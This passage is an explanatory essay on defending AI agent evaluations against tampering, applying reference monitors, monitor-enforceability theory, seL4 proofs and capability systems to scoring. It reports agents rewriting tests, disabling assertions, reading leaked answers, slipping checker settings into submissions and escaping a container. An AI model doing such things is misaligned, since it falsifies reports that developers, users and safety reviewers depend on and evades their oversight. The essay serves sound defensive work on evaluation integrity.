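# Reference monitors and capability systems as protection against AI agents tampering with their own evaluation

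## How an agent's score is produced and where it can be tampered with

An AI agent is a language model that acts in a computer environment by running commands, editing files or calling tools. Developers and outside testers measure an agent by giving it tasks and then running a program, the scorer, on its work. People use the scores to rank models on public leaderboards, to help decide whether to release them, and as rewards in training. All of these uses depend on the agent not interfering with the scoring. But the scorer is software that often runs on the same machine as the agent, so the agent may be able to change it.

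Since the 1970s, computer security researchers have worked on the similar problem of protecting something on a computer from an untrusted program running on the same computer. One answer is the reference monitor, a tamperproof mechanism that checks every access a program makes to a protected object and is small enough to verify. A related idea is the capability, an unforgeable reference that names an object and grants specific rights to it. How well either can protect an agent's score depends on what the score is computed from.

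### The path of one score

Suppose an engineer asks a coding agent to repair a faulty program, and the repair will be scored with 40 tests that the agent has not seen. The software that runs the exercise, called the harness, starts a clean environment, copies in the program and the instructions, passes the agent's commands to the environment and records them. The agent reads and edits files, runs the program and tries again. When it stops, the harness brings in the hidden tests and runs them against the repaired program, and 28 pass. The scorer divides 28 by 40 and records a score of 0.70, which the harness sends to a leaderboard or a training process. In training, the path by which the score reaches the process that updates the model is called the reward channel.

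*Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, scores its programming tasks by the share of hidden tests that pass, so a solution that passes 28 of 40 tests earns 0.7. Other benchmarks are all-or-nothing. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bugs from open-source Python projects, where a solution must fix the failing tests without breaking the passing ones. Under that rule, 28 out of 40 earns zero. An agent that falsifies test results gains 0.025 for each failure it changes to a pass under partial credit, but under all-or-nothing scoring it gains nothing unless it changes all twelve.

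Six objects lie on the path, and a change to each has a different effect.

| Object | Role in the example | Effect of a change |
|---|---|---|
| Task files | The faulty program and its instructions | A real repair raises the score honestly; an edit that merely satisfies the tests raises it without fixing the bug |
| Hidden tests | 40 checks with their expected results | Rewriting the 12 that fail turns 0.70 into 1.00 |
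| Scorer code | Runs the tests, counts passes, divides | Can yield any number, whatever the tests find |
| Settings and libraries | Determine which tests run, what counts as a failure, and which tools the tests call | Same as changing the scorer, though its own code stays intact |
| Action record | Log of the agent's commands and edits | Leaves 0.70 alone but hides how it came about |
| Reported score | The number the harness passes on | Replaces 0.70 after an honest calculation |

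The task files are harder to protect because the agent has to change them, which rules out locking the whole workspace. Someone has to decide which files are the agent's work and which belong to the scoring. *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) studies machine-learning tasks in which the scoring code sits in the same editable folder as the code the agent is supposed to improve. In their protected settings, Atinafu and Cohen compute the score from a clean copy of the scoring code that the agent cannot edit, and they call the result the true metric, as opposed to the reported one. If an agent in the 40-test example had rewritten the failing tests, the reported score would be 1.00, the true score 0.70 and the inflation 0.30. A gap alone does not prove tampering, since noise can make two calculations disagree, so they label a mismatch inconclusive unless they also find an edit to the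 scorer or a forbidden read.

Settings that control scoring are easy to overlook. Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026), in *BenchShield*, describe a case from Terminal-Bench 3, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The agent had to prove a theorem in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. The scorer ran in its own environment and rebuilt the project from scratch. But the source files the agent was allowed to submit could also contain a setting that controlled the proof checker, and an invalid proof received full marks. The scorer's environment remained isolated, but nothing within the submission separated the proof being checked from the checker's configuration.

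Scoring can also go wrong without any tampering. In *Who Grades the Agent?*, Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues (2026) compared existing scorers with their own more isolated design. They found five attempts, all on one task, in which the tests had crashed and the original scorer counted them as passed.

In the last step of scoring, the harness usually just reads some text. In Harbor, a framework for running and scoring agents, each task's test script writes the reward to a file. The reward is more trustworthy when fewer programs could have written to that file.

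Testers use the action record to check scores afterwards. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, has too many of these records for people to read, so it has language models check them against a list of known ways to cheat, as it describes in *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*. Even when nobody alters it, a record of the agent's actions omits what happened on the host machine, such as which files the scorer received and where the final number came from, as Zheng and colleagues point out.

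### Tampering, gaming and answer leakage

Tampering means changing the scorer, its inputs, its records or the reported score instead of doing the task. For example, if a test expects a program to print 12 but it prints 13, the agent might change the expected value to 13. CAISI found agents making such edits on SWE-bench Verified, but the edits did not raise their scores because the scoring system restores the original test files before running them.

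Gaming means earning a score from an intact scorer without doing what its test was meant to measure. In another of CAISI's logs, OpenAI's o4-mini had to fix a bug that made an assertion fail (an assertion is a line that stops a program when something is wrong). The model disabled the assertion instead of fixing the bug, and the unmodified hidden tests passed.

Answer leakage means the agent obtains reference answers or test data it was not meant to see. For example, Anthropic found that its model Claude did unusually well on some internal tasks because it had looked through the version history left over from earlier attempts.

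Other writers classify these cases differently. Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* uses "cheating" for any solution that exploits a gap between what a task should measure and how someone implemented it, and divides it into solution contamination (roughly, answer leakage) and grader gaming. The disabled assertion counts as grader gaming in this scheme, while Houlamy and colleagues list it as tampering with acceptance checks. The reason to class it as gaming is that the assertion was part of the program the agent was free to edit, so no barrier around the scorer would have stopped the edit. Tampering and answer leakage violate restrictions that a mechanism could in principle enforce, whereas gaming uses only permitted actions.

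None of the three terms depends on motive. An agent that reads the answers in an old log has seen them, even if it sincerely believes it may read the log. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* likewise applies its label without necessarily implying deceptive intent.

A reader also can't tell from the score which of these happened, if any. Zheng and colleagues describe a second Terminal-Bench 3 task, in which the agent had to work out which customer records belonged together. Two runs scored 1.00. In one, the agent built a method from the records, and in the other, it found the correct groupings published online and copied them into the required format.

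### Why a fixed exam is different

In a multiple-choice exam, the model receives a question and returns a letter, and a script compares the letter with the key. The score can be misleading, for instance if the model's training data included the questions and answers. But the model can't change the key, because the letter it returns is its only influence on the script.

Giving an agent a command line removes that limit. *Background*, from NIST, the US standards institute that houses CAISI, attributes many new unintended routes through a task to the ability to write and run code. While it works, an agent can alter files, replace tools and leave processes running, and the scorer may later depend on any of them. If the agent also has internet access, it may be able to find the answers by searching.

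The agent can still influence its score after it has finished, because the 40 tests have to run the program to check it, and the agent wrote part of that program. Houlamy and colleagues treat this as the hard part of scoring, since the agent's code can report false results or interfere with the tests around it. Tasks that end in plain data are closer to the exam. In one Terminal-Bench task, the agent looks at a picture of a chessboard and writes the winning moves to a file, which a scorer can read without running anything the agent made.

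### What a false score costs

Tampering on a published benchmark leads to wrong comparisons between models. Companies use the scores to choose a model, and researchers use them to decide what to work on. NIST reports that models' performance dropped by about 15% when Scale AI, a company that tests models, blocked access to Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks. Loopholes also put models that don't exploit them at a disadvantage to those that do.

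Safety tests before release affect what precautions a developer takes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) sorts three new models by capability level in areas such as cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and matches safeguards to those levels. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, tested one of the three, GPT-5.6 Sol, on software tasks to estimate its time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long the task takes a human, that the model completes half the time. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated cheating, which it considers to include exploiting bugs in the test environment and using strategies that the task forbids.

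| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark results and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far beyond its predecessors and could not fully automate AI research. Counting the shortcuts as successes makes a model look more capable, and so more dangerous, than it has shown itself to be. METR's standard practice is to count them as failures, which may understate the model's capability because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly if the shortcut had been unavailable.

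In training, a false score changes the agent, because reinforcement learning makes whatever behavior earned a high reward more likely. If an agent gets 1.00 for rewriting twelve tests, the update makes it more likely to rewrite tests again, and it may do so in the next benchmark or safety test. Training and evaluation often use the same machinery. Harbor's documentation, for example, describes a trial, which is one attempt at a task, as "a rollout that produces a reward", and "rollout" is the usual term for an attempt in reinforcement learning.

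### Sandboxes and what they leave trusted

Testers usually confine an agent to a sandbox, an environment that limits what the programs inside it can reach. The most common kind is a container, which gives a group of programs their own view of files and the network but still uses the host machine's kernel, the core of the operating system that controls the hardware and every program's access to it. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and runs its own kernel, so a flaw in that kernel does not by itself expose the host.

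A stronger sandbox is mostly the wrong remedy for tampering. Houlamy and colleagues argue that moving from containers to virtual machines would not stop the known attacks on scoring, because those attacks use access that the benchmark itself grants. If the agent, the faulty program and the 40 tests share a virtual machine, the host computer is safer, but the tests are as exposed as before.

Scorer separation helps protect the tests by running the scorer in an environment the agent never had access to, on only the declared outputs of the agent's work. Harbor (2026) added an option for this in May that transfers only files on a declared list from the agent's sandbox to the scorer's. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) also halts the agent's container before the scoring environment starts. A weaker measure is to keep one sandbox and add the tests after the agent has stopped. The agent then cannot read the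 tests in the sandbox while it works, but any changes it made to the tools the tests call remain. Even with full separation, the program the agent produced runs in the same environment as the tests.

The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the protection to hold. "Trusted" means relied upon, whether or not that reliance is deserved. If the 40 tests run in the agent's own container, the base includes every tool in that container that the tests call, and the agent may have been able to modify those tools. Running the tests outside the agent's container removes that container from the base. The base still includes the machine, its kernel, the container software, the harness, the scorer and the code that transfers files between the two environments.

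Which of these failures a protection mechanism can rule out depends on its assumptions, and existing designs differ a good deal in what they assume. Atinafu and Cohen treat escapes from the operating system's controls as out of scope. Houlamy and colleagues assume that containers enforce their configured boundaries, although they also report that in July 2026 agents under test at OpenAI escaped a container through a publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel. *DreamBench-SWE* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work over several sessions, claims to isolate its files but explicitly does not claim to isolate its network. None of these designs claims to prevent gaming. Houlamy and colleagues leave weak tests to the people who write the tasks. Zheng and colleagues' model checks six structural conditions automatically, but they leave the seventh, whether a pass means what the benchmark intended,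 for review.

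## The reference monitor requirements and what can be proved about them

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers, because buying a separate machine for each level of secrecy or clearing every user to the highest level was expensive. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reports the results of a panel of security experts who spent seven months on the problem. The panel worried most about the malicious user, someone with a legitimate account who writes a program that takes over the operating system. Locked rooms and secure phone lines keep outsiders away from a computer, but they don't help against someone who already has permission to run programs on it.

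An agent with a command line has the same kind of access. Anderson assumed a hostile user, but the design does not depend on motive, so a mechanism that stops a hostile program from changing a file also stops a confused one.

Anderson thought that the computers of the day could safely run a query system, in which users can only look things up in a database, but could not protect anything from users who wrote their own programs. A model taking a multiple-choice exam is like a user of the query system, while an agent working on a task is like a user who writes programs.

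### Anderson's three requirements

A secure system, in Anderson's account, has to limit each program's references to other programs and data to those that some outside authority has approved. Anderson uses the word "subjects" for whatever makes a reference, such as a user or a running program, and "objects" for whatever a subject refers to, such as a file, a device or another program. An access matrix lists the subjects down the side and the objects across the top, and each cell holds the permitted operations, such as read, write or execute. The reference monitor checks every reference against this matrix. Any hardware and software that does the checking has to meet three requirements:

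- It must be tamperproof. If a program can alter the mechanism, its checks are worthless.
- The system must always invoke it. If some programs can skip the check, they become part of the security mechanism, and people have to protect and analyze them too.
- It must be small enough for people to analyze and test completely. Otherwise nobody knows whether it works correctly in every case.

The size limit exists because attacking a large system is a poor test of whether it is secure. In 1972 "tiger teams" were already breaking into computers to show how insecure they were, and Anderson knew of no team that had failed. If a team had failed, nobody would have known whether the system was secure. The same is true of a benchmark whose developers had an agent attack the scorer and found no way to cheat.

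Anderson used a commercial system, GCOS III on a Honeywell computer, to show how a real design falls short. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which is a simple form of reference monitoring. But programs had to call the operating system to read or write data, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check switched off, so the system did not always invoke its monitor. The operating system itself did not qualify as a reference monitor either. It had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyze completely, and it was not tamperproof, since several teams had broken into it. Anderson thought that every other commercial system had similar faults, and that nobody could fix them by adding security to a finished design.

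### The requirements applied to the 40 tests

In the example of the agent that repairs a faulty program, the main subject is the agent, including every process its commands start. The repaired program is a separate subject once the tests begin to run it, because the agent wrote part of it. The objects are the files, records and results on the path to the score. A policy for this example might look like this:

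| Subject | Program under repair | Hidden tests | Scorer code, settings and libraries | Action record | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's commands | Read, write, run | None | None | None | None |
| Repaired program, during the tests | Read | None | None | None | None |
| Scorer | Read, run | Read, run | Read, run | None | Write |
| Harness | Read, write | Read, write | Read, write, start | Append | Read |

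The monitor is whatever checks the accesses in the table, which in most harnesses means the kernel's file permissions and the container's boundary. The scorer is separate from the monitor and is one of the things that need protection. An agent with administrator rights inside its container can usually change the file permissions there, so they are not tamperproof. The container's boundary may still hold, because the host's kernel enforces it from outside.

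A system fails to invoke its monitor whenever there is a second, unchecked way to reach an object. Claude used leftover version history this way, and a lock on the answer file would not have protected the copy there. In the Lean task from Terminal-Bench 3, the agent could not enter the scorer's environment, but its submission carried a setting into that environment. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder call the requirement to check every access complete mediation, and they include startup, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation. For the 40 tests, the requirement applies both when the harness copies them in and when it collects the result.

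The repaired program is the hardest subject to restrict because many test suites load the program they test into their own process. The operating system then treats the tests and the agent's code as one subject, so it can't give the agent's code fewer rights than the tests. The policy in the table is still sensible, but a monitor that works at the level of processes can't enforce it.

The size requirement applies to the trusted computing base, which is the code that must be correct for the table to hold. When the 40 tests run in the agent's own container, nobody analyzes all of that code for one benchmark task.

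Saltzer and Schroeder list eight design principles for protection mechanisms. They present the principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, so a violation is a reason to examine the design more closely. Three of the principles apply directly to scoring.

Least privilege means every program should run with only the rights it needs. The agent needs to write to the faulty program, but the scorer only needs to read it. Libraries are an awkward case because an honest repair may require the agent to install or upgrade one. Giving the scorer its own copies lets the agent change libraries without changing the ones the tests call.

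Fail-safe defaults means that access rules should list what is allowed, so that anything nobody thought about stays closed. Saltzer and Schroeder prefer this because people notice the mistakes it produces. If a list of permissions leaves out a file that the agent needs, honest work fails and somebody complains, whereas nobody complains when a list of prohibitions leaves out the answer file and scores go up. Harbor follows this principle by listing the files that may pass from the agent's sandbox to the scorer. The score should likewise default to failure. In Houlamy and colleagues' work, five attempts passed because the tests had crashed and the scorer defaulted to success.

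Economy of mechanism means keeping the design small and simple. A flaw that opens an unwanted access path doesn't show up in normal use, because normal users don't look for such paths. People have to find it by reading the code line by line, which they can only do if the code is short.

Saltzer and Schroeder are skeptical of recording violations instead of using more elaborate mechanisms to prevent them. A record helps only if the intruder can't change it, and a clever intruder can often erase the traces on a computer. Harnesses that rely on a later review of the agent's actions therefore need to protect the record of those actions as carefully as the tests.

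### Why a rule in the prompt is not a monitor

Developers often write rules such as "do not modify the tests" into an agent's instructions. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared coding agents with operating systems and concluded that such rules meet none of Anderson's requirements.

A rule in the prompt isn't tamperproof, because it is text in the same input as the user's request, the contents of files and the output of tools. Li and colleagues point out that the model can't tell them apart, so a sentence in a file may override the rule. The rule can also disappear by accident, since the software around an agent shortens long conversations and sometimes drops standing instructions.

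The system doesn't invoke the rule either. The rule can influence which commands the model outputs, but if the model outputs a command that edits a test, the harness runs it without checking it against the prompt. Only the model interprets the rule, and the model is far too large for anyone to analyze completely. Such a rule may well make tampering rarer. But Anderson asked for a mechanism that works even when the program it restricts is trying to get around it, and here the model is both the program and the mechanism.

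Developers can also have a second model review each command before it runs. If the harness sends every command to the reviewer, this satisfies the requirement that the system always invoke the check. But Li and colleagues found a model-based permission monitor that received text the agent controlled, which gives the agent a way to influence the check. The reviewing model is also no easier to analyze than the agent.

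Ordinary code can fail in the same way if it is in the wrong place. Li and colleagues ran thirteen experiments on three command-line agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. Access checks applied to individual tools and not to the whole process, so when the file-editing tool refused to write to a file, the agent could still write to it through the shell. All three products also accepted a forged entry in a saved conversation as a message from the user. The experiments tested whether each boundary holds, not how often agents cross one.

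Li and colleagues found more such gaps when they looked in current agents for counterparts to 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks. Only 11 had an equivalent with its protection intact, and 65 had no equivalent at all. The study counted protections inside the agent's own software, so putting the whole agent in a sandbox doesn't change the result. For scoring, the sandbox matters more than these internal protections, provided that the tests and the scorer are outside it.

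### What a monitor can enforce by stopping a program

Even a perfect reference monitor can enforce only certain kinds of rule. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) works out which kinds can be enforced by monitors that check each step a program is about to take and stop the program if the step would break the rule. This class includes reference monitors and firewalls. Such a monitor can base its decision on what the program has done so far and the step it is about to take, but not on later steps or on what the program would have done in other circumstances.

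Schneider represents an execution as a sequence of steps, σ, and writes P̂(σ) for "σ is acceptable". A monitor can enforce a policy only if three conditions hold:

- The policy judges each execution on its own. A program satisfies the policy exactly when P̂(σ) is true for every execution σ it can produce.
- A violation is permanent. If P̂(τ) is false for a finite execution τ, then P̂(τσ) is false for every continuation σ.
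- A violation happens at a definite point. If P̂(σ) is false, then P̂ is already false for the first i steps of σ, for some number i.

Policies that meet these conditions are safety properties, which informally means that nothing bad ever happens.

"The agent never writes to the hidden tests" is a safety property. Suppose the agent reads the faulty program, edits it, runs it and then tries to write to the test file. Only the fourth step would violate the property, and nothing the agent did afterwards could undo the violation, even restoring the original file. So the monitor can allow the first three steps and stop the agent just before the fourth.

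A monitor can also base its decisions on earlier events. One of Schneider's examples forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. The monitor changes state when the program reads a file, and from then on it stops the program if it tries to send. Several monitors can run together, in which case the program must satisfy all of their policies. A harness could have separate monitors for files and for the network.

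In practice, however, someone has to define "send" or "write" completely. Schneider warns that a system may offer many ways to send a message, some obvious and others buried deep inside it. In Li and colleagues' experiment with the file tool and the shell, for example, the rule against writing was enforceable, but the check covered only one kind of write.

"The bug was truly fixed" fails the condition that violations be permanent, because the bug is still there before the agent's first edit. A monitor that stopped the agent for that reason would never let it start. The larger problem is that the agent's accesses don't show whether it fixed the bug. An agent that corrects a faulty calculation and an agent that disables the assertion that detects the error both open the same file, write to it and close it.

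Recording the contents of each write doesn't solve this either. The monitor would have to determine how the edited program behaves on inputs that nobody has tried, and no procedure can do that for every program. It would also have to compare that behavior with what the engineer wanted, which isn't part of the execution. The 40 tests are a substitute for this judgment. A monitor can guarantee that they ran unaltered, but it can't make them a better substitute, so it doesn't prevent an agent from gaming them.

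Answer leakage falls between these two cases. A rule that the agent must never open the answer key is a safety property, but a rule that its solution must not depend on the key isn't, because it concerns the flow of information. Schneider explains that whether information flows from one value to another depends on what happens in other possible executions. Knowing whether an agent's answer depended on the key would require knowing what the agent would have answered if the key had been different.

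Monitors described as stopping information flow therefore enforce a stricter rule, which can forbid harmless behavior. In the Terminal-Bench 3 task about customer records, one agent found the correct groupings online. Cutting off internet access would have prevented that, but it would also have kept agents from reading online documentation.

### Monitors that hold back or insert actions

Many real monitors can do more than stop the program. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), studied monitors that can suppress a program's actions and insert others. They proved that such monitors can enforce every reasonable safety property and some policies that are not safety properties.

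One of their examples is a rule that a program that does anything at all must eventually perform an audit. A program breaks this rule with its first action, but can still comply by performing the audit later. If a monitor can only stop programs, stopping them at the first action also blocks those that would have performed the audit, but if it waits, the audit may never happen. A stronger monitor can hold back a program's actions while letting the program continue as if they had happened, then release them all when the audit takes place. Databases handle transactions in much the same way, making a group of changes permanent only when the whole group is complete.

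Ligatti and colleagues show that this technique works for what they call renewal properties. An endless execution satisfies such a property exactly when it returns to an acceptable state infinitely often, even if it passes through unacceptable states in between.

Scorer separation resembles this kind of monitoring. The agent edits only a copy, and the harness decides at the end which files to pass on. The harness can therefore enforce a rule such as "the submitted program must compile", even though the program will often fail to compile while the agent is working on it. It can't enforce "the bug was truly fixed", because Ligatti and colleagues require a procedure that decides whether the held-back actions are acceptable, and no such procedure exists for that rule.

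A monitor can't hold back some actions. In an example from Ligatti and colleagues, it can't report an email as sent without sending it, wait for the reply, and then block the email. The same limit applies when an agent contacts any outside service during a task.

A monitor also can't stop time from passing, and Schneider noticed that this makes some safety properties unenforceable. Basin, Jugé and colleagues later generalized this in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012) by distinguishing actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. A policy is enforceable only if every violation comes from an action that the monitor can prevent. In their examples, a monitor can enforce a ban on logging in for three time units after a failure, because it can block the login. It can't enforce a rule that requires a delivery within three time units of every request, because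 the passing of time causes the violation.

An evaluation with a one-hour limit has both kinds of rule. A harness can stop the agent from acting after the hour is up, but it can't ensure that the agent submits a solution before then. Reviewers who read the action record after a run can only observe the agent's actions, in Basin and colleagues' terms, so they can throw out a false score but can't prevent the tampering.

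### What the seL4 proofs establish

All of these results assume that the monitor works. As evidence, Anderson wanted a proof that the design is secure and a demonstration that the actual system matches the design. The most complete example is seL4, an operating-system kernel with computer-checked proofs that it does what its specification describes.

The seL4 kernel has about 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code (Heiser, *seL4*, 2026). It is small because it is a microkernel, which leaves out everything that can run as an ordinary program. File systems, network software and device drivers run outside it, where the kernel can isolate them from one another. seL4 controls access with capabilities.

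The central proof is of functional correctness. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014) describe the kernel at three levels: an abstract specification of what it should do, a more detailed specification translated automatically from a prototype, and the C code. They proved that each level implements the one above it. As long as the proof's assumptions hold, the kernel therefore never crashes or enters an infinite loop, and no program can subvert it with a malformed request. On some processors, a separate tool checks that the compiled code matches the C code, which removes the compiler from the trusted computing base.

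Most of the effort went into invariants, statements about the kernel's data that stay true whatever the kernel does. Klein and colleagues proved more than 150 of them, including that every reference the kernel might use points to an object of the expected type.

A correct implementation of a bad specification would still be insecure, so the developers also proved security properties of the specification. Klein and colleagues start from a policy that resembles Anderson's matrix. They label each program and object, and the policy specifies what authority each label has over the others, such as Read, Write or Grant (the authority to pass rights on). They then prove authority confinement, which means that if no program has more authority than the policy allows, none will after the kernel's next step. It follows that if the system starts within the policy, no program can ever accumulate rights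 that the policy doesn't give it.

The theorem holds only for policies under which no untrusted program has complete control over anything with a different label and no label can grant rights to another. A system can include programs that break these conditions, but someone has to verify separately that they don't abuse their authority. A harness that copies tests into place and starts the scorer would probably be one of these programs.

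The integrity proof builds on this and shows that a program can't change any part of the system without authorization. If the agent and the 40 hidden tests had different labels, and the policy gave the agent no way to write to the tests, a theorem about the kernel would imply that the agent never writes to them.

The seL4 confidentiality proof shows that a program can't learn information from others without authorization. Schneider showed that no monitor can enforce this kind of policy by observing one execution. The proof is consistent with his result because the seL4 developers reasoned in advance about everything the kernel could do, and Schneider explicitly excludes such analysis from the result.

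Heiser reports that seL4's original correctness proof took 11 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,500 lines of C, not counting the reusable tools. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, estimates about 25 person-years for the design, documentation, code and proof together, and puts the verified code at 7,500 lines. The proofs have grown as the kernel has changed, and according to seL4's *Fact Sheet* they are now 1.3 million lines long.

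Heiser says that the effort of a proof grows with the square of the size of the specification, so a specification twice as long takes about four times the work. This is a strong reason to verify small components, such as an engine that decides which of an agent's tool calls to allow. In early trials, Heiser's group found that automated tools could handle simple components of under 500 lines.

The seL4 project reports no functional correctness defects in the verified code since the developers finished the proof in 2009. Unverified versions of the kernel, including those for several processor cores, have had defects, and so has every kind of unverified code inside the verified versions, such as the code that starts the kernel. This contrast is better evidence that verification works than a clean record alone would be, because the same developers wrote both kinds of code.

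### What the proofs assume

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the assumptions behind the kernel's proofs. Some concern small parts of the kernel that the proofs leave out, including about 340 lines of ARM assembly code and 1,200 lines of startup code. People have reviewed these parts by hand.

The proofs also assume that the hardware works as specified. The guarantees no longer apply if a chip has a design flaw or someone can disturb its memory. Devices are a particular concern because some can write directly to memory without going through the processor. The kernel can't check those writes by itself, so the developers assume that such devices are absent or behave correctly. NICTA (2013), the Australian research institute where much of the work was done, presented the confidentiality proof for a system with direct memory access switched off and no interrupts from devices.

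Timing is the biggest gap for confidentiality. The proof covers information that passes through the kernel's stored data, but a program may also learn something from how long an operation takes. The developers know that their model leaves out such channels, so the theorem that secrets do not leak holds only for the channels in the model. Integrity doesn't depend on the absence of timing leaks, because a leak might reveal something about the hidden tests to an agent but would not let the agent change them.

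The verification is also incomplete. In March 2026, Heiser reported that it applied only to a single processor core and that the confidentiality proof did not yet cover 64-bit Arm processors. The version with strict controls on processor time was also unverified, though that work was expected to be completed in 2027. The single-core limit matters for evaluation because servers that run many agents at once have many cores.

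Finally, someone has to configure the system correctly. According to the seL4 project, integrity requires that isolated components have no write access to each other. Confidentiality holds only between groups of programs that the kernel schedules separately. For some configurations, the developers have also verified the startup software that sets up access rights from a written description.

### Comparison with a container-based harness

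Most harnesses rely on containers, which share the host machine's kernel. Heiser estimates that mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines of code. An older rule of thumb is one to three bugs per thousand lines, and Heiser concludes that these systems contain thousands of faults even if code has improved since. Linux has about ten critical exploits a year. These figures overstate the risk for any one machine, since much of Linux is drivers that a given machine never loads. But GCOS III, with at most 300,000 instructions, was already too large to meet Anderson's size requirement, and the agents that escaped a container at OpenAI in July 2026 used a flaw in the Linux kernel.

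| What has to work correctly | Container-based harness | System built on seL4 |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel | Part of a system with tens of millions of lines, no correctness proof | 10,000 to 12,000 lines, mostly proved |
| Compiler for the kernel | Trusted | Checked by a separate tool on some processors |
| Software that sets up the isolation | Container software, trusted | Proved in some configurations |
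| Hardware | Trusted | Trusted |
| Harness, scorer and test libraries | Trusted | Trusted |

The harness and the scorer stay in the trusted computing base either way. The kernel proofs don't cover a scorer that counts a crash as a pass, or one that reads its settings from the agent's submission.

Replacing the kernel would also be hard in practice. seL4 has no file system, networking or device drivers, and Heiser calls it "the assembly language of OSes". Developers have used it in military drones and electric cars, whose software is far more predictable than a coding agent that may install any package. seL4 can run Linux inside a virtual machine and isolate that virtual machine from everything else. But the Linux inside is no smaller, and only Linux protects anything that shares the virtual machine with the agent.

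A stronger kernel would help most against agents that break out of their sandbox. It would not stop agents from tampering through access the benchmark grants them, because a verified kernel enforces whatever policy its operators choose. If they let the agent write to the folder that holds the 40 tests, the integrity theorem still holds, but the agent can still raise its score from 0.70 to 1.00.

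## Capability systems and the problem of confining a program

A verified kernel enforces whatever access its operators configure, so someone still has to decide what the agent should be able to reach. With ordinary file permissions, that means deciding who may use each object on the machine. In a capability system, a program starts with no access and can act only on objects for which it has received a reference.

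Computer scientists proposed capability systems in the mid-1960s for machines that ran many people's programs at once. Each running program had a list of capabilities. Each entry pointed to an object, such as an area of memory, and specified what the program could do with it, for example read it but not write to it. The operating system kept the list, so a program could use its third capability by giving the number 3 but couldn't invent a new entry. When it started another program, it could copy entries into the new program's list, with the same rights or fewer.

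### Capabilities and access lists

Most operating systems use access lists instead of capabilities, according to *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026). An access list belongs to an object and records who may do what with it. In an access matrix, which the computer scientist Butler Lampson described in 1971, each column corresponds to an access list and each row to a capability list.

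Suppose the agent in the 40-test example tries to overwrite the hidden tests. On a system with access lists, the agent's commands run under a user account and can try to open any file by its path. The kernel checks the tests' access list and denies the request because the list doesn't include the agent's account. This works only if someone has set the list correctly for the tests, every spare copy of them and every library the scorer loads.

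On a capability system, the harness would start the agent with a reference to its workspace, read-only references to the compiler and other tools, and a reference to one submission slot for its finished work. The agent would have no reference to the tests or the scorer. Guessing that the tests are in a folder called "tests" would not help it, because the system has no operation that turns a name into access. The agent also could not reach a forgotten copy of the tests unless it was in the workspace.

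*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) argues that access lists and capability systems differ in how the matrix changes while programs run. Many people have concluded that the two designs are equivalent because storing a matrix by columns or by rows preserves the same information. An access list has to name the subjects it covers, and those names are hard to keep up to date when programs start and stop all the time. In practice, therefore, access lists name user accounts rather than individual running programs. If a harness runs the tests and the agent's program under the same account, such a list cannot give them different rights. A capability system can, because each running program has its own list.

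The two designs also differ in how they limit the power to change access. Someone who can edit one entry in a file's access list can usually edit all of them, but a program in a capability system can pass on only the capabilities it holds. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (Rajani, Garg and Rezk) models both designs in a programming-language setting and proves that they are fundamentally different.

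### The confused deputy

Access lists cause a problem when one program does work for another. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy illustrates this with a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. Users could give the compiler the name of a file for optional debugging output. The staff then made the compiler collect statistics on which language features people used and store them in SYSX, in a file called STAT, so they gave it a license to write to any file in that directory. SYSX also contained BILL, the file with the billing information.

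One user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The compiler passed that name to the operating system in a request to open the file for writing. The operating system granted the request because the compiler's license permitted it, and the compiler overwrote the billing information with debugging output.

Hardy goes through the obvious repairs and rejects them:

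- The compiler could refuse to write outside the user's own directory, but users had good reasons to send output elsewhere.
- It could refuse to write debugging output to SYSX, but that name didn't exist when programmers wrote the code, and some users might have legitimate access to the directory.
- It could refuse to write to BILL, but SYSX contained other sensitive files, and someone would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared.

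The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until the staff gave the compiler the license. To notice the problem, they would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between its own authority and its user's. Some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and the change covered only authority over files. The rules for when a program could open a file also kept growing, and the last time Hardy wrote them down, they contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

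Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources and no way to specify which one to use. With capabilities, it would hold a reference to STAT for the statistics, and the user would pass it a reference to the file for the debugging output. A user who couldn't write to BILL would have no writable reference to BILL to pass. Miller and colleagues use the term "ambient authority" for authority that a program exercises without selecting it, as the compiler did when it opened BILL.

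### A scorer that runs submitted code

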